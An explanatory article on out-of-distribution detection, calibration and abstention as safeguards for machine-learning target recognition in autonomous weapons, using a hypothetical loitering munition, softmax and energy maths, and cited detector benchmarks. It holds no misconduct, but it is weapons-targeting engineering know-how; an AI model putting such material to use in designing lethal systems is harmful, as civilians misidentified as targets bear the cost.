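# Out-of-Distribution Detection and Abstention as Safeguards for Autonomous Targeting

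## What it means for a weapon to recognize unfamiliar inputs and hold fire

Once a human activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Some of these weapons identify targets by machine learning, using software trained on labelled examples to tell, say, a tank from a truck. This software can fail badly on things its examples did not cover, and it may give no sign that it has failed. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods are designed to catch these cases by scoring how unfamiliar each input is compared with the training data and flagging any input whose score passes a threshold. The system can respond to a flag by abstaining, which means declining to classify the input or, in a weapon, holding fire. It can also abstain when a familiar input is too ambiguous to classify.

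Much of the research on out-of-distribution detection and abstention concerns civilian systems such as self-driving cars and diagnostic software. The basic ideas apply to weapons with little change, but weapons are used in much worse conditions.

### Autonomous weapons

Several states share the definition of an autonomous weapon put forward by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a human activates the weapon, and sensor readings then trigger the use of force when they fit a generalized "target profile", such as the shape or infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, so it includes landmines and the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves and software that helps a human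 choose targets. Militaries today generally use autonomous weapons against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships.

On 4 September 2026 a United Nations group of governmental experts adopted a similar characterization by consensus. It covers weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, when no human operator intervenes. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that the components may be spread across a network, and that the sensor supplying the data for an attack may change with the circumstances. This matters for machine learning because a classifier trained on pictures from one drone's camera may receive pictures from another's. The characterization does not yet bind any state. According to *Russia and the United States block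 legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a treaty conference in November 2026 failed to open negotiations on legal rules, and states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument of unsettled legal status.

### One engagement, step by step

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds something to attack. A hypothetical one that hunts armored vehicles would attack through the same chain of four stages that *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses to describe autonomous systems: sense, understand, decide and act.

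A human operator sets the search area and the permitted target types, then launches the weapon. Its camera and infrared sensor produce a stream of images. An object detector searches each image for anything shaped like a vehicle and cuts out that region. The OOD detector scores how unfamiliar the region is. The classifier then computes a raw score for each class on its list, here tank, troop carrier, armored ambulance and truck, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest probability is the softmax confidence.

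The munition then applies a release rule, which might require that the top class is a permitted target, the confidence is at least 0.95, and the OOD score is below its limit. It dives if every condition holds and otherwise abstains. The ICRC holds that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and remains accountable for the attack's lawfulness. It therefore rejects describing an attack as the machine's decision, although engineers speak of the machine "deciding" at this stage.

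The munition therefore has two separate grounds for holding fire, at different points in the chain. In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, a philosophical study of classifiers that can decline to answer, Schuster (2024) distinguishes checks that run before the classifier from checks that run after it. An earlier check has only the input to work with, while a later one can use the classifier's certainty about its answer.

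The OOD detector and the classifier can only check objects that the object detector has found. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) describes four general types of crash in data on self-driving cars in San Francisco, and the first two are missed detections and possible false detections. In the munition, the two checks may still stop an attack after a false detection. But if the object detector overlooks a civilian car parked beside a tank, the car is never scored, and the attack on the tank goes ahead.

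### Training data and the closed world

The classifier learns from a training set of n examples, each pairing an input xᵢ (an image) with the correct label yᵢ (tank, truck and so on). Training searches a large family of functions f that map images to labels. In the simple version that Schuster sets out, a loss function l(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) equals 0 if f gives the right label and 1 if it gives a wrong one, and the search keeps the f with the smallest total loss over all n examples. Real systems use more elaborate losses and add terms that discourage over-fitting, but the principle is the same.

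The sum covers only the training examples, so an image unlike any of them has no direct influence on which function is chosen. The chosen function can only return a label from its list. If a tracked combine harvester drives into view, an ordinary classifier with the four classes above will label it a tank, a troop carrier, an ambulance or a truck. Designers can add a fifth class meaning "none of these", but they have to train it on examples too, and those examples will cover only the unusual inputs that somebody thought to collect.

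Developers often justify using a trained classifier on new images by assuming that the training images, the test images and the images in use are all independent draws from the same probability distribution. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption. Testing on held-back images still relies on it if those images come from the same source as the training images. A score of 95% on such a test is good evidence of how the classifier will perform on further images of that kind, but it does not show how the classifier will perform on others.

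### A tank in the snow and a harvester

Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data a weapon encounters in use. Different forms of shift have different consequences for the weapon.

In covariate shift, the appearance of the inputs, p(x), changes, but the relationship between appearance and correct label, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. For the munition, the standard case is a known tank covered in snow or seen from an angle missing from the training images. The machine itself can also cause the shift, for instance when its camera starts to blur or a worn mounting begins to vibrate. The correct label is still among the classifier's options, so the classifier may well output it.

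Semantic shift occurs when a new class appears, such as the harvester or a type of armored vehicle that entered service after the training set was complete. The system cannot classify the new object correctly because none of its labels fits. Schuster makes the same distinction using a dog-breed classifier trained on summer pictures. The classifier may mislabel a dog in the snow, even though one of its labels is correct. It should abstain when shown a cat, because no breed label would be correct.

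The distinction affects what is lost by holding fire. Holding fire is correct for the harvester, but for the snow-covered tank it may mean forgoing an attack on a target the classifier would have identified correctly. A weapon that did so all winter would be of little use. Yet an OOD detector can flag both vehicles because both look unlike the training data, and a score that measures only unfamiliarity is not enough to distinguish them.

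The correct response to an image can also change while the image stays the same, and no measure of appearance can detect this shift in p(y|x). If friendly troops capture an enemy tank and drive it away, for example, the tank still looks exactly like what the classifier learned, but it should no longer be targeted.

### Ambiguous inputs and new ones

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguous or noisy data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. More training data can usually reduce epistemic uncertainty but generally not aleatoric uncertainty.

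Armies sometimes build an armored ambulance on the same hull as a troop carrier. From a distance, in infrared, the hull may be the only feature the munition can detect. Suppose the training set holds thousands of images of both vehicles, and the two sets of images overlap almost completely at this range. A good classifier will then put the probability of each vehicle near one half. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and thousands more images of the same grainy sort will not remove it. The uncertainty about the harvester is epistemic because the training set contained nothing like it, and a few hundred labelled pictures might be enough to remove that uncertainty.

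These correspond to two reasons for holding fire, which Schuster calls ambiguity abstention and outlier abstention. In ambiguity abstention, the system holds fire because too many answers seem likely. In outlier abstention, it does so because the input is too far from anything in the training set. A system can detect an outlier without labels by comparing the new image with the training images. Detecting ambiguity requires the labels, and often the trained model as well, because it depends on how the classes overlap. Schuster reports the view that outlier abstention typically reflects epistemic uncertainty, while ambiguity abstention has more to do with aleatoric uncertainty. This correspondence is loose but good enough to work with.

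If the classifier cannot distinguish an ambulance from a troop carrier, a closer pass may resolve the doubt by revealing a red cross that the earlier image did not show. A closer pass over the harvester would produce a sharper image, but the classifier would still have no label for harvesters.

### The operational design domain

Engineers state the conditions in which a system is meant to work and for which they have argued its safety. They call these conditions the operational design domain, and the safety argument does not hold outside them. For the munition, the domain might be open farmland in daylight from April to October, with visibility above two kilometers.

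A system can stay inside its domain and still meet inputs its model has not learned. Hodge and colleagues explain this using a traffic-sign reader in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training set may hold so few pictures of it that the model never learns it. The model may also miss a third sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting function happened not to cover that sign.

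The munition has counterparts to all of these. A village in January is outside its domain, and a clock and a satellite-navigation receiver could establish that without machine learning. A bridge-laying tank in a July wheat field is inside the domain but may appear in only a dozen training images, and an OOD detector is meant for inputs like that. The remaining gap occurs when the training set has plenty of pictures of an object, such as an armored recovery vehicle, but training failed to fit them. A detector that measures distance from the training images will rate the vehicle as familiar, and the classifier will still get it wrong. Hodge and colleagues reasonably count this gap as out-of-distribution relative to the model. Being unlike the training data is therefore not quite the same as being beyond what the model learned, and detectors differ in which of the two they track.

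### Why war produces unfamiliar inputs

In *Known Unknowns*, a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) report on data problems in military systems, Holland Michel (2021) argues that an autonomous system works as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop and test it. Conflict makes each of these conditions harder to meet because "there will always be more variability in the real-world data of the battlefield" than in the limited sample used to develop and test the system (UNIDIR report, quoted in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*). Smoke, wreckage and improvised armor change how a vehicle looks, and armies bring in new equipment during a long war. Armies also hide their vehicles and deceive enemy sensors, which is one reason the ICRC considers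 autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

Some data problems are not distribution shift. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, name four common ones: incomplete data, low-quality data, incorrect or false data, and a mismatch between development and deployment. The last is distribution shift by definition. Low-quality data often are too, since mud on a lens makes an image unlike the clean ones in the training set. False data are different, because a good decoy produces sensor data that match the classifier's training examples of real targets, so a test for unfamiliarity may not flag it.

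Popular Science also describes an October 2020 demonstration in which an executive of a military sensor company presented a targeting algorithm as able to tell military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the algorithm marked a person walking through a parking lot and a tree as identical targets. This single anecdote does not establish that either image was unfamiliar to the algorithm, but it illustrates that success at one distinction implies little about success at another.

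The title *Known Unknowns* refers to failures that are certain to happen but impossible to foresee in detail. In a statement from UNIDIR (2021), Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". If that is right, listing the possible failures in advance and testing for each will never be enough. OOD detection is attractive because it needs no such list, and designers have to describe only what is familiar. Spazian and colleagues caution that technical remedies in general may not be fully effective and may bring new risks.

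### Being accurate, being calibrated and noticing the unfamiliar

People discussing whether a weapon "knows what it is looking at" tend to conflate three abilities that engineers have to build and measure separately.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. If the classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, its accuracy on that test is 95%.

Calibration is agreement between a classifier's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If a classifier reports about 90% confidence on each of 400 images and gets 360 of them right, it is well calibrated at that level. A classifier can be accurate but poorly calibrated, such as one that is right 95% of the time but reports 99.9% confidence for every image. It can also be perfectly calibrated but too inaccurate for any commander to want, such as one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence.

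Calibration is also an average over a group. The 40 errors among those 400 images could include every harvester in the set, and the 90% figure would still be correct. If the test contained no harvesters, good calibration on it is no evidence about the confidence the system will assign to a harvester.

An OOD detector flags unfamiliar inputs without classifying them. It may flag the harvester correctly even if the classifier is poor, or pass an ordinary picture of a tank that the classifier then gets wrong. OOD detection also does not replace calibration. Even a perfect detector would let through the armored ambulance on the troop carrier's hull, because the training set was full of such images. A classifier prevents that attack if its confidence stays near 50% when the image could show either vehicle.

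## Why a classifier can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar inputs

In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well under perfect conditions, when it looked for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanted view. When it looked for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost straight above, its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent". Simpson was more worried by its confidence, which was about 90%. He called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

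Little else about the test is public. Defense One's story does not name the program, give the number of images or explain how the program measured confidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so outsiders can't tell which change caused the failure. Later accounts add errors or embellishments but no data. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* calls the missiles surface-to-air, and a 2026 story in Air Force Times describes the 25% result as coming from "real conditions", which Defense One did not report. The test illustrates the problem well but is weak evidence of how common it is.

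Maven, another US military targeting system, has also shown a large drop in accuracy. The Air Force Times story cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall but less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures cover only accuracy, while Simpson's example was unusual because of its confidence figure. A classifier can stay confident while its accuracy collapses partly because of how it computes confidence.

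### How raw scores become probabilities

A classifier with K classes computes a raw score z for each class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

The softmax function takes the exponential of each raw score, which makes every term positive, then divides each term by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a classifier has three classes (tank, troop carrier and truck) and gives an image raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The probability of a tank is 54.6 / 58.3, or about 94%.

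Doubling the scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises the tank's probability to 99.7%. The image and the ranking of the classes haven't changed, so there is no new evidence that the object is a tank. But if the munition's release rule requires a confidence of at least 0.95, only the doubled scores meet it.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Subtracting 10 from each of the original scores gives −6, −9 and −10, but the tank's probability is still 94%, because only the differences between scores affect the result. An object that fits every class badly can therefore receive the same confidence as one that fits the tank class well, as long as "tank" leads by the same margins.

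The softmax formula has no term for "something else", so it divides all the probability among the known classes. If those classes are tank, troop carrier and truck, a combine harvester gets three probabilities that add up to 100%, and the largest must be at least one third. At best, softmax confidence estimates how likely the top label is if the object belongs to one of the known classes, not whether it belongs to one.

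### How training inflates the scores

Training tends to push scores apart, but they can still be close. If the harvester's three scores were nearly equal, the classifier's confidence would be close to 33% and the munition would hold fire.

The simple loss function described earlier counts mistakes. Most classifiers instead train on cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If the image in the example really shows a tank, the loss is 0.066 with the scores 4, 1 and 0. Doubling the scores to 8, 2 and 0 lowers the loss to 0.003. Both sets of scores give the right label, but training favors the larger scores.

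In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied the effect of this pressure in a simple case, linear classifiers trained on data that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. No finite set of weights minimizes the loss on such data, so under gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method, the weights keep growing, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Their direction converges, so the boundary between the classes eventually almost stops moving while confidence continues to rise. Real training stops after a finite number of steps and often penalizes large weights, so the scores become large but not infinite.

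The growth also affects images from outside the training set. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The overall size of the network's raw scores grew both on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, which were not part of its training. In one illustration, the network gave a familiar image and an unfamiliar one the same confidence of 1.0.

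Wei and colleagues then changed the loss so that the network could not reduce it by enlarging its scores. The two confidences in the illustration became 0.66 and 0.14. The second is close to 0.10, which is what each of ten equally likely classes would receive. One pair of images is weak evidence of how large the benefit is, but it suggests that developers can reduce some overconfidence by changing how they train the network.

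### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier's confidence can rise as inputs become less like the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this happens at extreme distances for a large family of networks.

The theorem concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A network of ReLUs with a linear final layer divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the score for class k is a linear function of the input x, vₖ·x + aₖ, where vₖ is a list of weights and aₖ is a constant.

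Multiplying every value of an input x by an increasing number α moves the input along a straight line away from the origin. The network has finitely many linear regions, and the line cannot re-enter a region it has left, so it eventually enters one last region and stays there. In that region, the score for class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ. The class with the largest vₖ·x eventually leads every other class by a margin that grows linearly with α, so the classifier's confidence in that class approaches 100%.

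The theorem holds for almost every starting input under three conditions:

- The network computes a piecewise linear function, as ReLU networks do.
- No two classes have identical weights vₖ within the same region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.
- The inputs can be arbitrarily large.

Images don't meet the last condition because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tested the effect in practice by scaling up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor was only 8.1. When they forced the scaled images back into the permitted range of pixel values, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them.

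The effect was smaller on ordinary photographs. The same network had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on house numbers, which is much too high because none of its ten labels was correct for a house number. Confidence still carried some information about whether an image was unfamiliar, which is why researchers also use it as a simple OOD score.

The theorem does not apply to some newer designs. Many current vision models use layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network separately for each input. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) shows that this keeps the raw scores within a fixed bound, so confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 100%. Batch normalization, an older technique that takes its scaling from the training data, does not guarantee such a bound. Even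 with bounded scores, confidence can still be high. For example, scores of 8, 2 and 0 give a confidence of 99.7%.

For the munition, the theorem matters mainly because it shows that a ReLU network has no built-in tendency to become less certain as inputs get farther from its training data. Developers have to add that behavior and then measure whether it works. The theorem doesn't predict how confident the network will be about a harvester in a field, because it applies only in the limit of infinite distance from the training data.

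### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure of how far a classifier is from being calibrated is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an engineer sorts test images into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the images:

ECE = Σ (images in band / all images) × |accuracy − average confidence|

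The following invented figures show how the munition's classifier performs on 1,000 summer images like those in its training set and on 1,000 images of the same vehicles in snow.

| Confidence band | Average confidence | Summer images | Summer accuracy | Snow images | Snow accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.80 | 0.70 | 200 | 0.70 | 300 | 0.40 |
| 0.80–0.95 | 0.90 | 300 | 0.88 | 300 | 0.50 |
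| 0.95–1.00 | 0.99 | 500 | 0.98 | 400 | 0.60 |

In summer, the gaps between confidence and accuracy in the three confidence bands are 0, 0.02 and 0.01, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.011. In snow, the gaps grow to 0.30, 0.40 and 0.39, and the ECE rises to 0.366. The top band matters most for a weapon with a confidence limit of 0.95, and the number of wrong answers that pass this limit rises from 10 in summer to 160 in snow.

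ECE is always at least the difference between overall confidence and overall accuracy, however one draws the confidence bands. If Simpson's 90% was an average softmax confidence, the Air Force program's ECE on the near-vertical images was at least 0.65.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) notes that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how confidence scores are divided into bands and is sensitive to small test sets. Because ECE is an average, it can also hide a large error in a rare but dangerous group.

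### Temperature scaling

Calibration became a prominent concern in deep learning after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that large new networks were more accurate but less well calibrated than the small older ones they had replaced. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an old five-layer design. Calibration worsened as networks became deeper and wider, and as developers reduced the penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause, but they observed the effect of cross-entropy in one training run, where the loss on test images got worse while the error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. The network was becoming better at choosing labels but worse at estimating probabilities, which a developer who looked only at accuracy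 would have missed.

Their remedy is temperature scaling. After training, an engineer divides all the raw scores by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 2 turns the scores 8, 2 and 0 back into 4, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 99.7% to 94%. The ranking does not change, so accuracy stays the same. The engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images held back from training. For the 110-layer network, this reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

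Guo and colleagues' method depends on their closed-world assumption. The temperature is chosen so that the scores match the classifier's accuracy on the held-back images. In the invented example, an engineer could use summer images to find a temperature that makes 99% confidence mean roughly 99% accuracy in summer. But snow changes how often the classifier is right at a given score, and the summer images contain no information about that change. Labelled snow images would help, but if the developers had them, they could also have trained the classifier on them.

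The harvester is an even harder case. Every label the munition can give it is wrong, so its accuracy on harvesters is zero, but with the three classes in the worked example, softmax confidence cannot fall below one third at any temperature. A very high temperature would bring confidence on the harvester close to one third, but it would also lower confidence on every ordinary tank so much that the munition would never fire.

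A poorly chosen temperature can also make a classifier more confident in its errors. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes chest X-ray models that researchers calibrated on one collection of X-rays and tested on another. The original temperatures did not consistently improve ECE on the new collection. Because they were below 1, they pushed confidence toward the extremes and made the models more confident in their wrong predictions, which a check of ECE alone could have missed.

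### Calibration of current vision models

Some newer networks behave differently from the older ones Guo and colleagues studied. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three of them, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. These models were underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images with effects such as fog, snow and blur, both accuracy and calibration error fell. Corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy, as it does in older models, which partly cancelled the initial underconfidence.

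This is good for safety, but it happens because the models' initial underconfidence offsets the overconfidence that corruption causes. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence, and the safety margin with it. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images to 0.016, but under the heaviest corruption it left EVA worse calibrated than it was without scaling.

The advantage also disappeared on medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted the newer models to classify skin lesions, and calibration error again rose along with classification error as they corrupted the images. They suspect the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive training on large amounts of similar data, not from the networks' design.

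Roschewitz and colleagues report somewhat more hopeful results from 420 models trained on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of medical scanner or geographical location. Models adapted from foundation models, which developers first train on very large and varied collections of images, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Combining several networks also helped, as did including a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, when fitting the calibration of a single network. But improvements under shift often made calibration worse on familiar images. This could lead a weapon to hold fire on tanks that its classifier would have identified correctly.

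Overhead imagery is closer to what a targeting system receives, and classifiers can be badly overconfident on it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into features, on satellite and aerial pictures, training a simple classifier on top of each fixed encoder. On clean images, average accuracy was 0.84 and most of the models were well calibrated. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, accuracy fell to 0.15, while expected calibration error ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across encoders. Low accuracy is unavoidable under complete cloud cover, but a useful confidence score would have fallen too, and almost all of the models became overconfident.

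Encoders trained on satellite or aerial imagery were more overconfident under corruption than those trained on everyday photographs. Under moderately heavy cloud, their average ECE was 0.400, and temperature scaling left it almost unchanged at 0.403. Lehmann and colleagues found that the specialized encoders' internal features changed less when the image deteriorated, which may be why their confidence changed so little. They treat this as a hypothesis, since the two groups of encoders also differed in size and design. They simulated the corruptions and did not test what happens when developers retrain the whole network.

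Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have a similar problem. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) reports that they frequently give incorrect answers with high certainty, and *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) describes severe overconfidence when such models assess their own outputs.

These studies don't include a fielded weapon, so the calibration of current targeting classifiers is not publicly known. It is probably worse than the results on web photographs suggest. Defense One points out that developers can collect pictures of pedestrians and streetlights much more easily than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles, and military archives may hold plenty of images from one viewpoint and very few from others. A targeting classifier is therefore likely to lack the large supply of similar images that seems to have helped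 the newer models on ImageNet.

Lehmann and colleagues also tested abstention by discarding the least confident 10% of a model's predictions and measuring the accuracy of the rest. This improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit shrank to almost nothing as the corruption became heavier, because many of the wrong predictions were among the confident ones. They suggest basing abstention on the network's internal features, which can reflect a change in the image even when softmax confidence does not.

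## How out-of-distribution detectors work

Developers usually set an OOD detector's threshold using familiar images alone, for example so that 95% of them pass, because they rarely have examples of what the detector is meant to catch. Detectors differ mainly in the source of the unfamiliarity score, which can be the classifier's probabilities, raw scores or internal features, or a separate model.

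### Scoring a detector on 1,000 objects

Suppose the munition's detector checks 1,000 objects, of which 900 are vehicles of the kinds in the training set and 100 are other things, such as harvesters. Researchers usually report two figures for a test like this.

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate as its threshold changes. AUROC is the area under that curve. It is also the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar object as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The 1,000 objects form 900 × 100 = 90,000 such pairs, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.84 ranks 75,600 pairs correctly and 14,400 wrongly. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

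FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. In most papers "positive" means familiar, so the threshold is set to pass 95% of the familiar vehicles, or 855 of the 900, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar objects that also pass. At an FPR95 of 65%, the detector passes 65 of the 100 unfamiliar objects to the classifier and stops the other 35, along with 45 familiar vehicles. The same detector can easily have an AUROC of 0.84. FPR95 is more informative for a weapon, because only the objects that pass can be attacked by mistake.

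Some papers reverse the definition, so their FPR95 figures can't be compared with the others. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats unfamiliar inputs as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Under this definition, a detector with an FPR95 of 38.5% catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar objects but also flags about 347 of the 900 ordinary vehicles.

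Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common unfamiliar objects are. If only 10 of the 1,000 objects were unfamiliar, the detector with an FPR95 of 65% would flag about 50 ordinary vehicles and three or four unfamiliar objects.

### Softmax confidence

The simplest detector uses the classifier's softmax confidence and requires no extra training or data. Its unfamiliarity score is 1 − max pₖ, where pₖ is the probability the classifier assigns to class k. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for other methods.

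Classifiers are often overconfident, but their confidence can still be useful for detection because a detector only has to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its average confidence was 91%, yet the AUROC was 0.90 because the network was usually even more confident about real digits. When they showed photographs of scenes to a network trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence was 72% and the AUROC was 0.95.

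The method fails when an unfamiliar input looks much more like one known class than like the others. This may happen with a harvester that has tracks and a boxy hull. Hendrycks and Gimpel saw a similar effect in text. They trained a network to label parts of speech in newspaper articles and then used it on other writing. The AUROC was 0.80 for tweets but only 0.61 for blog posts, whose style is closer to that of a newspaper.

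### The energy score

Softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores, which can be useful for detection. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep it by using the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. With the temperature set to 1, the energy of an input is

E(x) = −log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

where z₁ to z_K are the raw scores. A higher energy means a less familiar input.

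Two images might have raw scores of (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10) for tank, troop carrier and truck. The exponentials of the first set add up to 58.3, and the natural logarithm of 58.3 is 4.07, so the first image has an energy of −4.07. Every score in the second set is 10 higher, which lowers the energy to −14.07. Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between scores, so it is 94% for both images. With a threshold of −10, the detector would flag the first image and pass the second.

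The level of the scores is informative because training with cross-entropy tends to lower the energy of the training images, as Liu and colleagues show. They also show that the logarithm of softmax confidence equals the largest raw score plus the energy. In the example, 4 − 4.07 and 14 − 14.07 both give −0.07. Familiar images tend to have a higher largest score and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images.

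In one example from their paper, energy separated two images that softmax confidence barely distinguished. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 image a confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but the images' energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six sets of unfamiliar images, replacing softmax confidence with energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. Results were mixed on close-up photographs of textures, where FPR95 fell from 59% to 53% but AUROC worsened from 0.885 to 0.852.

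Energy depends entirely on the classifier's scores, so it fails when an unfamiliar object produces high scores. If the harvester's tracks strongly activate the features the network uses to recognize tanks, the harvester will have low energy and appear familiar. Energy can also fail far from the training data. In the theorem by Hein and colleagues on ReLU networks, the leading score eventually changes linearly as an input moves outward. If that score is rising, the energy falls without limit and the input appears increasingly familiar.

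### Distance in feature space

A classifier converts each image into a list of several hundred numbers, called features, before it computes the raw scores. Images of the same class tend to have similar features, so they form clusters. A detector can measure how far a new image's features are from these clusters.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely each feature normally varies. After training, an engineer runs the training images through the network and computes the average feature list μ_c of each class c. The engineer also computes a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around these averages and how they vary together. For a new image with features f(x), the score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

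d(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the average tank is at (10, 3). An image at (13, 3) is 3 units away in a straight line, but it differs only in the first feature, which varies a lot, so its score is 3²/2² = 2.25. An image at (10, 5) is only 2 units away, but its score is 2²/0.5² = 16. The detector treats the second image as much less familiar because tanks in the training set almost never differ that much from the average in the second feature.

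Lee and colleagues tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. FPR95 was 67.5% for softmax confidence and 45.5% for the plain Mahalanobis distance. It fell to 3.6% when they combined distances from several layers of the network and slightly altered each image to make it look more familiar before scoring it.

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cluster. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on a network's features and found they did not have this shape. Their detector, which does not need the assumption, stores a feature vector for every training image, scaled to length 1. It scores a new image by the distance from its vector to the k-th nearest stored vector. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. A larger k makes the score less sensitive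 to a single odd training image.

They compared several detectors on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. These are the FPR95 figures for four of them, where lower is better:

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 59.7% | 54.4% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 45.2% | 10.2% | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 54.6% | 27.5% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
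| Textures | 66.5% | 55.2% | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 62.5% | 42.8% | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 57.7% | 38.0% | 37.9% | 29.2% |

The nearest-neighbor detector has the best average, although it isn't the best on any single set. The Mahalanobis distance does best on three sets and worst on the other two. A developer who tested it only on house numbers and iSUN would expect it to miss fewer than one unfamiliar image in ten, but it misses more than eight in ten from Places365. A good result on one kind of unfamiliar image is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will do on another.

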